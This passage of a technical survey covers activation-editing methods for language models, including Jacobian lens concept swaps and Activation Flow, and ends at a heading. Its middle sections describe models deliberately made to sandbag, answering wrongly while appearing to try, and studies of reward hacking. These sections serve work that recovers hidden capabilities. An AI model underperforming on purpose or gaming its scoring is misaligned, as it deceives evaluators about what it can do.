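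Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts between maps, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Canada and Australia. The map for capitals got 12 of them right. They then kept its constant b but took the product βWs from the map for largest cities. This hybrid still named 12 capitals, although b alone named none. The reverse swap gave 8 largest cities instead of 12. Most of what makes a map specific to capitals therefore seems to be in the constant, which cancels when the map is inverted.

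If W is nearly the same for capitals and largest cities, an edit that changes Canada's capital may well change its largest city too, because only the target o′ − o in the formula still depends on the relation. One could check this directly by making the edit and then asking the model about another relation for the same subject. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) introduced such a test for methods that edit a model's weights, using new prompts about the edited person, place, organization or product.

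## Swapping one concept for another with the Jacobian lens

A relation map works for one kind of fact and is computed from examples of that kind. The *Jacobian lens*, the averaged Jacobian mentioned earlier, is computed from ordinary text alone and gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The edit that changed "8" to "6" in the spider prompt used two of these directions.

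### One vector per token

On a single prompt, let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, and let z be the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian ∂z/∂h over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer. Each row of the product W_U J, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, is the *lens vector* of one token.

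This is the direction that raises the token's logit the most on average, ignoring the final normalization. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

A Jacobian from one prompt combines the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses that word in that context. In the question about legs, strengthening "spider" raises the logit of "8". In a story about a cellar, it might raise the logits of "web" or "dark". Averaging over many prompts shrinks these effects because few other contexts share them, but it preserves the tendency to say "spider" sooner or later, which recurs in many contexts.

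According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), averaging favours directions whose effect is both large and consistent across contexts. Such a direction may explain almost none of the variation in the activations or almost all of it, so a method that looks for the largest differences between recorded activations could miss it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

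### Exchanging two coordinates

Let a be the lens vector of the concept to remove and b the lens vector of the concept to insert. The swap puts them side by side as the two columns of a matrix V and computes

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two numbers in c are the amounts of a and b that together come closest to h, and σ swaps them. The part of h perpendicular to both a and b stays the same.

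The pseudo-inverse matters because lens vectors are usually not perpendicular. Suppose "spider" has the vector a = (1, 0), "ant" has b = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = (2, 0), which is two units of "spider" and no "ant". The projection of h onto b is 1.2 because the two vectors overlap, so measuring both concepts by projection counts the overlap as both "spider" and "ant".

| Method | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" | Activation after the exchange | Its actual content |
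|---|---|---|---|---|
| projections | 2 | 1.2 | (1.68, 0.64) | 1.2 "spider" + 0.8 "ant" |
| pseudo-inverse | 2 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 "ant" |

After an exchange of projections, the activation would still contain more "spider" than "ant".

The formula also simplifies. Exchanging two numbers raises one by as much as it lowers the other, so the edit is always

(c_a − c_b)(b − a)

The swap moves the activation along the difference between the two lens vectors, and the pseudo-inverse determines only how far. In the example, projections give an edit in the right direction but only 40% of the correct length. Chanin and colleagues also subtracted one concept direction and added another, but with a strength they set in advance. Here the strength depends on the activation, so a swap does little if the original concept is barely present.

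The swap inverts only V, which requires inverting a 2 × 2 matrix, and never inverts the averaged Jacobian J. Each lens vector is a gradient computed with the transpose of J, so the small singular values of J can't inflate the edit. But the method doesn't control the output, because it doesn't solve for target logits and the later layers determine what follows from the new concept.

Swapping can still produce a very large edit when the two lens vectors are nearly parallel. With a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 0.2), the activation (1, 0.5) has coordinates −4 and 2.5, and the swap adds (−6.5, −1.3), which is about six times as long as the activation. The edit can't be this large if a and b have the same length, because the swap is then a mirror reflection and preserves the activation's length. But b − a is then small, so errors in estimating a and b may make up much of it.

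Gurnee and colleagues apply most swaps at every token position and across a band of layers. A second swap would undo the first, which is presumably why they call these swaps "clamped".

### Changing the word a model reports

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped the lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and it answered "Rugby". They chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and across categories, 88% of these reached the top five after the swap.

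A high rate is unsurprising, since each lens vector is constructed to make its word more likely. A comparison with concept vectors obtained without the lens is more informative. To get these, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a weighted sum of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The weighted sum accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

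They then repeated the naming test with each part, rescaling all the edits to the same size. Swaps along the lens part put the replacement in the top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect. The rescaling magnifies the lens part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder, so the test compares the effects of equal-sized edits in the two directions, not how much each part contributes to an ordinary activation.

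### Changing a step the model doesn't say

Swaps are a stronger test when the expected answer is a different word from the inserted concept. Gurnee and colleagues used 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question, and replaced that step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Jacobian lens vectors did substantially better than directions from the tuned lens or the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer.

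The vector for "spider" may already contain some of the vector for "8", which could confound the results. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then retrieving its number of legs.

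On the arithmetic prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", replacing the intermediate result 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing the earlier result, 21, with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Inserting the same number led to different answers depending on which result it replaced, so the swap can't merely have pushed the model towards one output. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition without using the lens vectors for these numbers.

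The researchers also split difference-of-means vectors for the intermediate concepts into a lens part and a remainder, as in the naming test. On 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 60% for the raw lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, even though the remainder held roughly 85–90% of the variance. Holding the lens coordinates at their original values reduced that rate to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers turning it back into lens components.

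### One swap for many questions

If a lens vector represents a concept in general, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent that Sonnet 4.5 gave. The full test covered four kinds of question for each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

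Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. After a failed swap, the model usually gave its original answer and ranked the intended one lower. Swaps failed more often for concepts whose lens vector had a low cosine similarity with the original activation. The formula predicts this, since a small coordinate c_a gives a small edit. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that number words have such small coordinates because the model may calculate with small numbers outside the lens directions, or because its representation of a number may not match the vector for the corresponding token.

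Some behaviour doesn't depend on the lens directions even when the concept is present. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with a question and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

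A swap on the length of a line of text gave a similar result. Raising counts in the forties by 20 changed the model's reported count from 46 to 65, but not where the model broke the line when continuing the text. Lens vectors are defined by their effect on words, so they can miss information that the model uses but isn't ready to name.

### The layers where a swap works

In roughly the first third of the model, the words the lens assigns to activations are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes a modified lens to address this. The modified lens has no advantage at recovering unstated concepts in the smallest models, but its advantage grows with model size.

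Swaps in deep layers fail for a different reason, which is that they come too late. *MicroLens* (2026) tested swaps at single layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, at the position of the word being swapped. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", swapping "undue" for "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens still mapped both words to formatting tokens. From layer 21 on, the swap came too late, as relation edits also do in deep layers.

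For some pairs of concepts, the swap fails at every layer. For example, "comfortable" first appeared among the lens's top five tokens at layer 23, which was too late to swap it for "unfold". Swapping at every position, as Gurnee and colleagues do, should help with the deep layers, because it also changes the copies of the concept that later positions have received.

### Concepts longer than one token

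The lens has no vector for a word that the tokenizer splits, so for "blackmail" it has only the vector for the fragment "black". To handle such words, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* from passages that end just before a given word. They average the final activations, subtract the average for other words, and multiply by the inverse covariance matrix. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens of the two names had no such effect.

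On one set of test prompts, template swaps worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. They worked much less well on other models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compared the template lens with its own method, Concept Lens, in 2,400 swaps on each of five models. Concept Lens promoted the intended answer in 27.6–60.9% of trials. On a stricter measure of clean swaps, Concept Lens scored 15.7–59.4% and the template lens scored 1.4–9.8%.

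In the same experiments, swaps worked best when they both removed the old concept and added the new one. With concept vectors based on the Jacobian lens, the complete swap was clean in 15.7–59.0% of trials, compared with 6.8–54.9% for only adding the new concept and less than 2% for only removing the old one. Using the R-lens instead raised the complete swap's rate on four of the five models, by up to 5.6 percentage points.

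Even with a vector for every phrase, a list of active concepts doesn't specify how they fit together. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" involve the same concepts in different roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) intervened on lens directions and found no sign that models use them to assign roles, but in two of three models, edits along the same directions changed the model's output about roles. A swap can therefore change a model's output about who did what without changing how it tracks the participants.

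### Tests on open models

Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review the paper before publication. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on the item the model named. They also worked on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but the poetry and arithmetic results didn't replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities.

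On questions with an unstated step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related in this model. If so, replacing France may work partly by replacing Paris directly. The test of swap timing was meant to rule out this possibility in Claude.

The reviewer finds the original evidence persuasive but expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for editing than for reading. Removing an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also magnifies the vector's error.

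In very small or old models, even reading concepts with the lens can fail. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the correct answer ranked in the thousands through many layers and reached single digits only at the last layer. Newer small models do better. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, reports a test on Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34.

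A related replacement method also works with images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a vision-language model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Editing the country components changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica".

*JLence*, a small reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, tested how specific the swaps are. In Gemma-2-9b-it, replacing France with China changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But the same edit changed the answer for Germany's capital from Berlin (probability 0.58) to Beijing (0.72). The edit did not affect Germany in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it did in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

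The swap from Spanish to French also made these models continue Spanish passages in French, which it did not do in Sonnet 4.5. *JLence* attributes the difference to model size, but implementation details could also be responsible, because the code follows a blog post's description of the method.

Overlapping lens vectors would explain the result for Germany. The pseudo-inverse separates France from China, but not from thousands of other tokens. Suppose all lens vectors have length 1, China's is perpendicular to the other two, and those for Germany and France have a cosine similarity of 0.8. An activation consisting only of "Germany" then has a France coordinate of 0.8, and the swap moves that amount to China. Adding Germany's vector as a third column of V would correct this error. But each added column that resembles the others brings V closer to being singular, which reintroduces the ill-conditioning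 that the two-vector swap mostly avoids.

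## Following the Jacobian along a path to target outputs

Hernandez and colleagues apply their inverted map once, starting from the original activation. A single step works if the target is close, but the Jacobian changes on the way to a distant target.

Suppose an output equals the square of one number in the activation. The number is 1, and the output should rise from 1 to 4, so the right edit is to add 1. The slope at the starting point is 2, so the linear approximation gives an edit of 3/2 = 1.5, and the output overshoots to 6.25.

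The remedy is to set waypoints and recompute the slope at each one. With a waypoint at 2.5, halfway to the target, the first edit is 1.5/2 = 0.75. It raises the number to 1.75 and the output to 3.06, past the waypoint. The next edit can be computed in two ways. An *Euler step* divides the second half of the planned change, 1.5, by the new slope, whatever the current output is. A *Gauss–Newton step* instead divides the difference between the next waypoint and the current output, here 0.94, so it also corrects the earlier overshoot.

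| Number of steps | Final output with Euler steps | Final output with Gauss–Newton steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 4.31 | 4.04 |

The errors can be just as large in a language model. Tan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly and computed edits to make it answer one of them correctly. At layers before the last, a single step typically left at least one of the four answer logits 7.8 to 11.7 away from its target. With 40 steps, the error was at most 0.02.

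*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) edits the activation at positions where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. The edit aims for a chosen output of a small function of the activation, so the Jacobian has an exact formula. This target is simpler than an output of the rest of the model, and at most four Gauss–Newton steps are enough to reach it. The method damps the inverse slightly and limits the edit's length to that of the activation. On average, the edited activations match their targets to within 10⁻⁴. Hitting a target doesn't guarantee any particular change in the model's output, because the calculation leaves out the later layers.

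Recomputing the Jacobian doesn't always help. *FishBack* recomputes it at every step in GPT-2 Small but not in its larger models, where, according to the paper, errors from re-estimating the matrix at each step did more harm than using an outdated one. Tan and colleagues avoid these errors by computing every row exactly.

### One shift for many questions

The *Activation Flow* method starts from k questions with known answers. For each question, it runs the model and records the activation at the last prompt position after some layer, along with the logits of the four answer letters. The target keeps the logits of the three wrong letters and sets the correct letter's logit to 5 above the highest of them. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 12, 18, 11 and 10 and the correct answer is A, the target is 23, 18, 11 and 10. A lead of 5 gives the correct letter at least 98% of the probability among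 the four letters.

The edit adds a single vector x to the activations of all k questions. Stacking the questions' logits gives a list of 4k numbers, and stacking their Jacobians gives a matrix J with 4k rows (160 rows for 40 questions).

Let γ(t) be a straight path through the space of logits, from the current logits at t = 0 to the targets at t = 1. The shift x(t) should change so that the model's logits stay on this path. By the chain rule, the logits change at the rate Jx′, where x′ is the rate at which the shift changes, so the requirement is

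J(x) x′ = γ′

The smallest x′ that satisfies this is

x′ = J(x)⁺ γ′

This equation uses the same pseudo-inverse as before, but to compute a velocity rather than the whole edit. If the path exists from t = 0 to t = 1, following it leads exactly to the targets. The truncated version replaces J⁺ with Jₘ⁺ at each point.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al.) also moves activations along a flow, but it learns the velocities from data instead of computing them from Jacobians.

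In practice, Tan and colleagues take 40 finite steps:

1. Set x = 0 and write down the target logits for the k questions.
2. At step n, place a waypoint n/40 of the way from the original logits to the targets.
3. Add the current x to all k activations, run the later layers, and compute the logits and the stacked Jacobian.
4. Subtract the current logits from the waypoint, multiply the difference by the full or truncated pseudo-inverse, and add the result to x.
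5. Repeat from step 2 until n = 40.

Step 4 includes the Gauss–Newton correction. Without it, every step requests the same fortieth of the total change.

The result x isn't added directly to new prompts. Tan and colleagues average the k shifted activations and subtract the average activation of the underperforming model on a pool of 80 questions. Rescaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction w. On a new prompt, they change the activation h at every token position to

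h + (τ − w·h)w

where τ is the coordinate of the average shifted activation along w. They call this operation a *graft*. Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, whereas the graft moves every activation to the same coordinate along w. They repeat the whole procedure at each layer and keep the layer whose graft answers the most of the k questions correctly.

### When the path exists

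The full pseudo-inverse can follow any path through the logits only where the 4k rows of J are independent. Tan and colleagues prove that if the rows are independent at the starting point, they are independent everywhere except on a set of volume zero. The determinant of JJᵀ is zero exactly where the rows are dependent, and in these models it is a real-analytic function of x, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, and independent rows at one point rule out the first case. The rows were independent at the start of every run below the last layer.

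The path can still end before it reaches the target. For example, suppose the output is tanh(x), which never reaches 1, and the target is 2. The slope is positive everywhere, but x grows without limit as the requested output approaches 1. A language model's logits are also bounded, because the final normalization limits the size of the vector that produces them. The exact path reaches its target only if the Jacobian's smallest singular value stays above some positive number along it.

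When only five directions are kept, the fifth and sixth singular values must stay apart, or the set of retained directions changes abruptly. The two values were never equal at any step, but in every set of runs below the last layer they came within 0.4% of each other at least once. There is therefore little theoretical assurance that the truncated version follows a smooth path, although each finite step is still well defined.

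At the last layer, the exact method fails for any group of two or more four-choice questions. Only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so the logits for question i are

W(hᵢ + x)/sᵢ

where W contains the unembedding rows for the four letters and sᵢ is the size of the shifted activation. The shift x can affect the logits only through the four numbers in Wx and the k sizes sᵢ, so J has at most 4 + k independent rows. With 40 questions, that is 44 instead of the required 160. No later computation depends on the question, so a shift that raises the logit of "A" for one question raises it for all of them, apart from the rescaling. Activation Flow reached none of its targets at this layer with four or more questions, but with a single question on Qwen it reached all of them.

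### Models made to answer wrongly

Tan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each made to underperform in two ways. A *prompt lock* is an instruction to give a wrong answer while appearing to try. An *adapter lock* is a small trained weight change that makes the model answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a password. The adapters come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026).

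Activation Flow uses only the correct answers and the locked model's activations, which an evaluator with an answer key would have. It does not use the password or an honest instruction. The experimenters have both, so they could compare the method with an *honest graft*, which is the same graft with honest activations in place of the computed ones. Its direction is therefore a difference of means.

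All the labelled questions came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy was measured on 100 other ARC-Easy questions, with these results for k = 40:

| Model and lock | Locked | Exact solution | Five directions | Honest graft | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Qwen, adapter | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Llama, prompt | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
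| Llama, adapter | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, prompt | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, adapter | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

With five directions, Activation Flow recovers most of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning a new adapter on the same 40 answers reached 0.88 on average, and the two methods were within 0.05 of each other on every lock except Mistral's prompt lock, where fine-tuning reached 0.88 and Activation Flow reached 0.69. The fine-tuned adapter for Qwen has about 10 million parameters, while the graft has 3,584.

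The edits also carried over to OpenBookQA, a second set of science questions that no method had used. Average accuracy there was 0.68 with five directions, 0.73 after fine-tuning and 0.79 for the honest models.

Fewer labelled questions gave weaker results. With five directions, the average over the six locks was 0.59 for k = 4 and 0.72 for k = 10. The figures for k = 40 are less certain because the pool of 80 questions gives only two separate groups of 40.

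### Hitting the targets and answering new questions

The edit that fits the labelled questions best is usually not the one that works best on new questions. With 40 labelled questions, the exact solution's accuracy fell from 0.92 on those questions to 0.61 on new ones, while the five-direction edit lost no accuracy. The five-direction edit did better than the exact solution on new questions in 16 of the 18 combinations of lock and k.

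The exact solution scores below 1 even on the questions used to compute it because the graft differs from the shift. The 40 steps compute x for the last position of each prompt, but the graft acts at every position and moves all activations to a common coordinate. On Mistral's adapter lock, the exact shifts reached their targets almost perfectly, but with the graft, the model answered only 65% of the same 40 questions correctly.

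The truncated version misses its targets by a wide margin. With k = 40, the worst of the four logits for a typical question ended 2.4 to 9.4 away from its target, depending on the lock. Some error of this kind is harmless, because raising all four logits equally doesn't change the answer.

Tan and colleagues also prove bounds on the final error of the continuous version without corrections. Let θ be the share of the target's squared length that lies along the retained output directions, averaged over the path. The error is between 1 − θ and √(1 − θ) times the length of the target change. For example, if five directions capture 30% of the target on average, the path ends at 70% to 84% of its original distance from the target. They didn't record θ in their experiments. The Gauss–Newton correction can reduce the error further.

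On Qwen's prompt lock, a milder cut-off that kept every singular value above a tenth of the largest gave an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the exact solution and 0.95 for five directions. This fits the idea that the weaker directions encode details of the labelled questions.

But Qwen's adapter locks don't fit it as well. Both exceptions among the 18 comparisons come from the adapter lock in the table, where the exact solution did better with 4 and 10 questions. Tan and colleagues then tested four more Qwen adapters, trained in the same way with different random seeds. With k = 40, the exact solution beat five directions on three of the four:

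| Qwen adapter | Exact solution | Five directions |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| second | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| third | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| fourth | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| fifth | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Here an edit that satisfied all 160 equations still worked on new questions, so exact solutions don't always overfit. For some locks, the change that restores honest answers may lie partly outside the five strongest directions. Tan and colleagues chose to use five directions before the experiments and didn't tune that number. An evaluator could compare several numbers of directions on labelled questions held back from the calculation, but this would leave fewer questions for computing the edit.

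### Solving for the questions together

Solving for all the questions at once matters more than the choice of cut-off. Tan and colleagues also computed a separate shift for each question and averaged the resulting activations before making the graft. With 40 questions on the two main Qwen locks, this method reached an accuracy of at most 0.27, while the shared shift with five directions reached at least 0.93.

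A shift computed from one question tends to push the model towards that question's answer letter. If the only labelled answer is C, a shift that makes the model say "C" satisfies the equations as well as one that makes it answer honestly. On Qwen's adapter lock, the edited model gave the labelled question's letter for 65 of the 100 test questions. It correctly answered 63% of the questions for which that letter was right, and 1% of the others.

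An invented example shows why averaging such shifts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that moving one unit along the first coordinate raises the logit of "A" by 3 relative to "B" on every question, and moving one unit along the second raises the correct answer's logit by 1 relative to the wrong answer's. The correct answer is A for question 1 and B for question 2, so the gradients of the correct answer's lead are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The goal is to raise each lead by 10.

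| Edit | Rise in question 1's lead | Rise in question 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| question 1 alone: (3, 1) | 10 | −8 |
| question 2 alone: (−3, 1) | −8 | 10 |
| average of the two: (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| both solved together: (0, 10) | 10 | 10 |

Each separate edit mainly changes the letter component because that is the shortest way to the target. Averaging the edits cancels the letter component but leaves the useful component at a tenth of the required strength. When the two questions share one edit, changing the letter component alone can't satisfy both equations, so the solution has to use the second coordinate.

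*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) makes a similar choice for a steering vector found by gradient descent. Instead of training one vector per example, it trains a single vector on 108 examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Training on the whole set is meant to keep the vector from pushing some examples into incoherent text. An example stops contributing once its loss is low enough.

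But a single labelled question was sometimes enough. On Qwen's prompt lock, one step of the exact method raised accuracy from 0.04 to 0.59 on average, while 40 steps from the same question reached only 0.42. Tan and colleagues suggest that a single step avoids overfitting because it misses its target. Accuracy varied widely with the question, from 0.01 to 0.94. On Qwen's adapter lock, the average stayed below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

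### Steps, corrections and gradient descent

With more labelled questions, taking many corrected steps helped on both main Qwen locks. These are the accuracies for five directions and k = 40:

| Lock | 1 step | 8 steps | 40 steps | 40 steps without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, adapter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The correction is especially useful with a truncated inverse, because a Gauss–Newton step includes the part of the target that earlier steps dropped, whereas an Euler step does not. At the new point, more of that part may lie along the five strongest directions.

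The adapter lock's jump from 0.01 to 0.93 resembles a threshold. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found a threshold in eleven models with password locks made by fine-tuning. They moved the activation's coordinate along an honest difference-of-means direction, and accuracy stayed at the locked level until the coordinate came close to its honest value. If the same holds along the computed direction, an edit that goes most of the way would leave accuracy at the locked level. Any single linear step would then be hard to get right, because the Jacobian at the start describes the flat region before the threshold.

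The path the logits took to their targets mattered less. Tan and colleagues also tried moving the logits to their targets one question at a time, while holding the other questions' logits fixed. This did better than moving all the logits together in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

With few questions, gradient descent on the squared error in the logits did better than Activation Flow when both used the same targets and graft. It averaged about 0.65 for k = 4, compared with 0.59 for Activation Flow with five directions. With 40 questions, gradient descent did worse on average and was sometimes erratic. On Mistral's prompt lock, its accuracy averaged 0.55 with a standard error of 0.30, so one group of 40 questions gave a good edit and the other a poor one.

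Gradient descent also took about six times as long on the Llama and Mistral locks. It ran for up to 1,000 steps, compared with 40 for Activation Flow, though each step used one backward pass rather than four. Tan and colleagues did not tune gradient descent's step size or stopping rule, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

### A different direction from the honest one

The computed directions are nearly perpendicular to the honest ones. Across 540 runs, the median absolute cosine between them was 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would have a median absolute cosine of about 0.01.

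The computed direction isn't arbitrary, though. Tan and colleagues computed it from two separate groups of 40 questions at the same layer, and the cosine between the two results was 0.71 to 0.92 with five directions. For honest directions, the cosine was at least 0.95.

Activation Flow's computed direction worked on two adapter locks where the honest direction failed. With k = 40 and five directions, Activation Flow reached 0.72 on Mistral's adapter and 0.82 on the fifth Qwen adapter, while the honest graft never exceeded 0.03 at any layer. The honest graft did better with few labelled questions. On the first Qwen adapter with k = 4, it reached 0.95 and Activation Flow only 0.32.

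The two methods also tend to select different layers. According to Tan and colleagues' causal model, early layers write an intention to underperform along one direction of the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. A single honest graft should therefore work only after the last such write and before the answer is determined. Eight locks had layers in this range. On those locks, the layer selected for the honest graft was in the range in 224 of 240 runs, compared with 103 for Activation Flow with five directions. So the computed edit may often work by some means other than undoing the lock's own signal.

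### Harder locks and longer answers

All of these results are for four-choice science questions, where the whole answer is one letter at one position. A longer answer would need targets for many tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it.

The locks are also artificial, and the adapter locks may be unusually easy to undo. Models with these locks learned to give the letter after the correct one, such as C when the answer is B. A model can do this reliably only if it still works out the right answer. If a model underperformed by never solving the problem, an edit might have much less to recover from its activations.

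Le and colleagues found some evidence that their honest direction transfers to more serious material. They computed it from school science questions, and it also restored hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding. Tan and colleagues didn't try this with computed directions, and they tested only locks made by prompts and by fine-tuning on wrong answers.

Their earlier study included a harder type of lock based on *circuit breaking*, which retrains a model to push its internal representations away from their original values. These locks change the whole activation through a band of layers, and the honest graft failed at every layer. Storing the attention keys and values that the password produces and inserting them at every layer still restored the full ability. That method requires the password, or at least a model that responds to one, so an evaluator with only an answer key can't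 use it.

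## Correcting activations at every layer by linear control

Activation Flow computes its edit in 40 steps but applies it at a single layer, and the effect may disappear in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer shifted the intended feature there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers carried the shift through to the output.

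One reason may be that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

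Fading matters because an edit seems to work only if it persists through most of the model's layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that adds a steering vector at one layer and subtracts the same vector at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it was done late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

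Control engineers handle such problems with feedback. They measure the state at every step and base the next correction on the measurement. Skifstad and colleagues apply this to language models by treating the layers as time steps.

### One layer and one number

Suppose a layer multiplies a number z by a, and we then add an edit u, so the next value is az + u. We want it close to a target z*, but we also want a small edit, so we minimize

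q(az + u − z*)² + ru²

where q is the penalty on missing the target and r the penalty on the edit. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives q(az + u − z*) + ru = 0, so

u = q(z* − az)/(q + r)

Without an edit, the value would miss the target by z* − az. The edit closes a fraction q/(q + r) of that gap. With r = 0, it closes the whole gap, as the plain inverse does. A positive r makes the edit smaller, and the ratio r/q corresponds to λ in Tikhonov regularization.

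For example, if a = 0.5, z = 4 and z* = 6, the next value without an edit is 2, so the gap to the target is 4. With q = r = 1, the edit is 2 and the next value becomes 4, halfway between 2 and the target.

### Planning backwards from the last layer

With several layers, the best edit also depends on how later layers change it. If a layer doubles every deviation, an edit made before that layer can be half the size of one made after it and have the same effect.

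The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which dates from around 1960, takes this into account. Let δz be the deviation of the activation from its target, and suppose that each layer's Jacobian A describes how the deviation changes:

δzₖ₊₁ = Aₖδzₖ + uₖ

LQR computes the edits at every layer together by minimizing the sum of the penalties δzₖᵀQₖδzₖ and uₖᵀRₖuₖ over the layers. The matrices Qₖ and Rₖ generalize q and r. Since the deviations depend linearly on the edits, this is one large Tikhonov problem whose unknowns are all the edits.

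The *Riccati recursion* solves it one layer at a time, starting from the end. It computes a matrix Sₖ such that δzᵀSₖδz is the lowest total penalty still achievable from layer k onwards. At the last layer T no edits remain, so S_T = Q_T. Each earlier layer then follows from the one after it:

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + Rₖ)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ

Sₖ = Qₖ + AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖ − Kₖ)

The matrix Kₖ, called the *gain*, gives the edit uₖ = −Kₖδzₖ. The first formula has the same form as the scalar solution, with Sₖ₊₁ in place of q because a deviation at the next layer affects all the layers after it.

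The recursion inverts one matrix per layer, Sₖ₊₁ + Rₖ, and never inverts the Jacobian. Since R is positive definite, this inverse always exists, and small singular values of A can't make the edit grow without bound.

In the scalar case with q = r = 1, if every layer doubles deviations, the gain is 1 at the last step, 1.5 one step earlier and 1.6 before that. The regulator therefore corrects early errors strongly, before they grow. If every layer halves deviations, the gain stays between 0.25 and 0.27, because most of the error shrinks away without correction.

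### The controller in a language model

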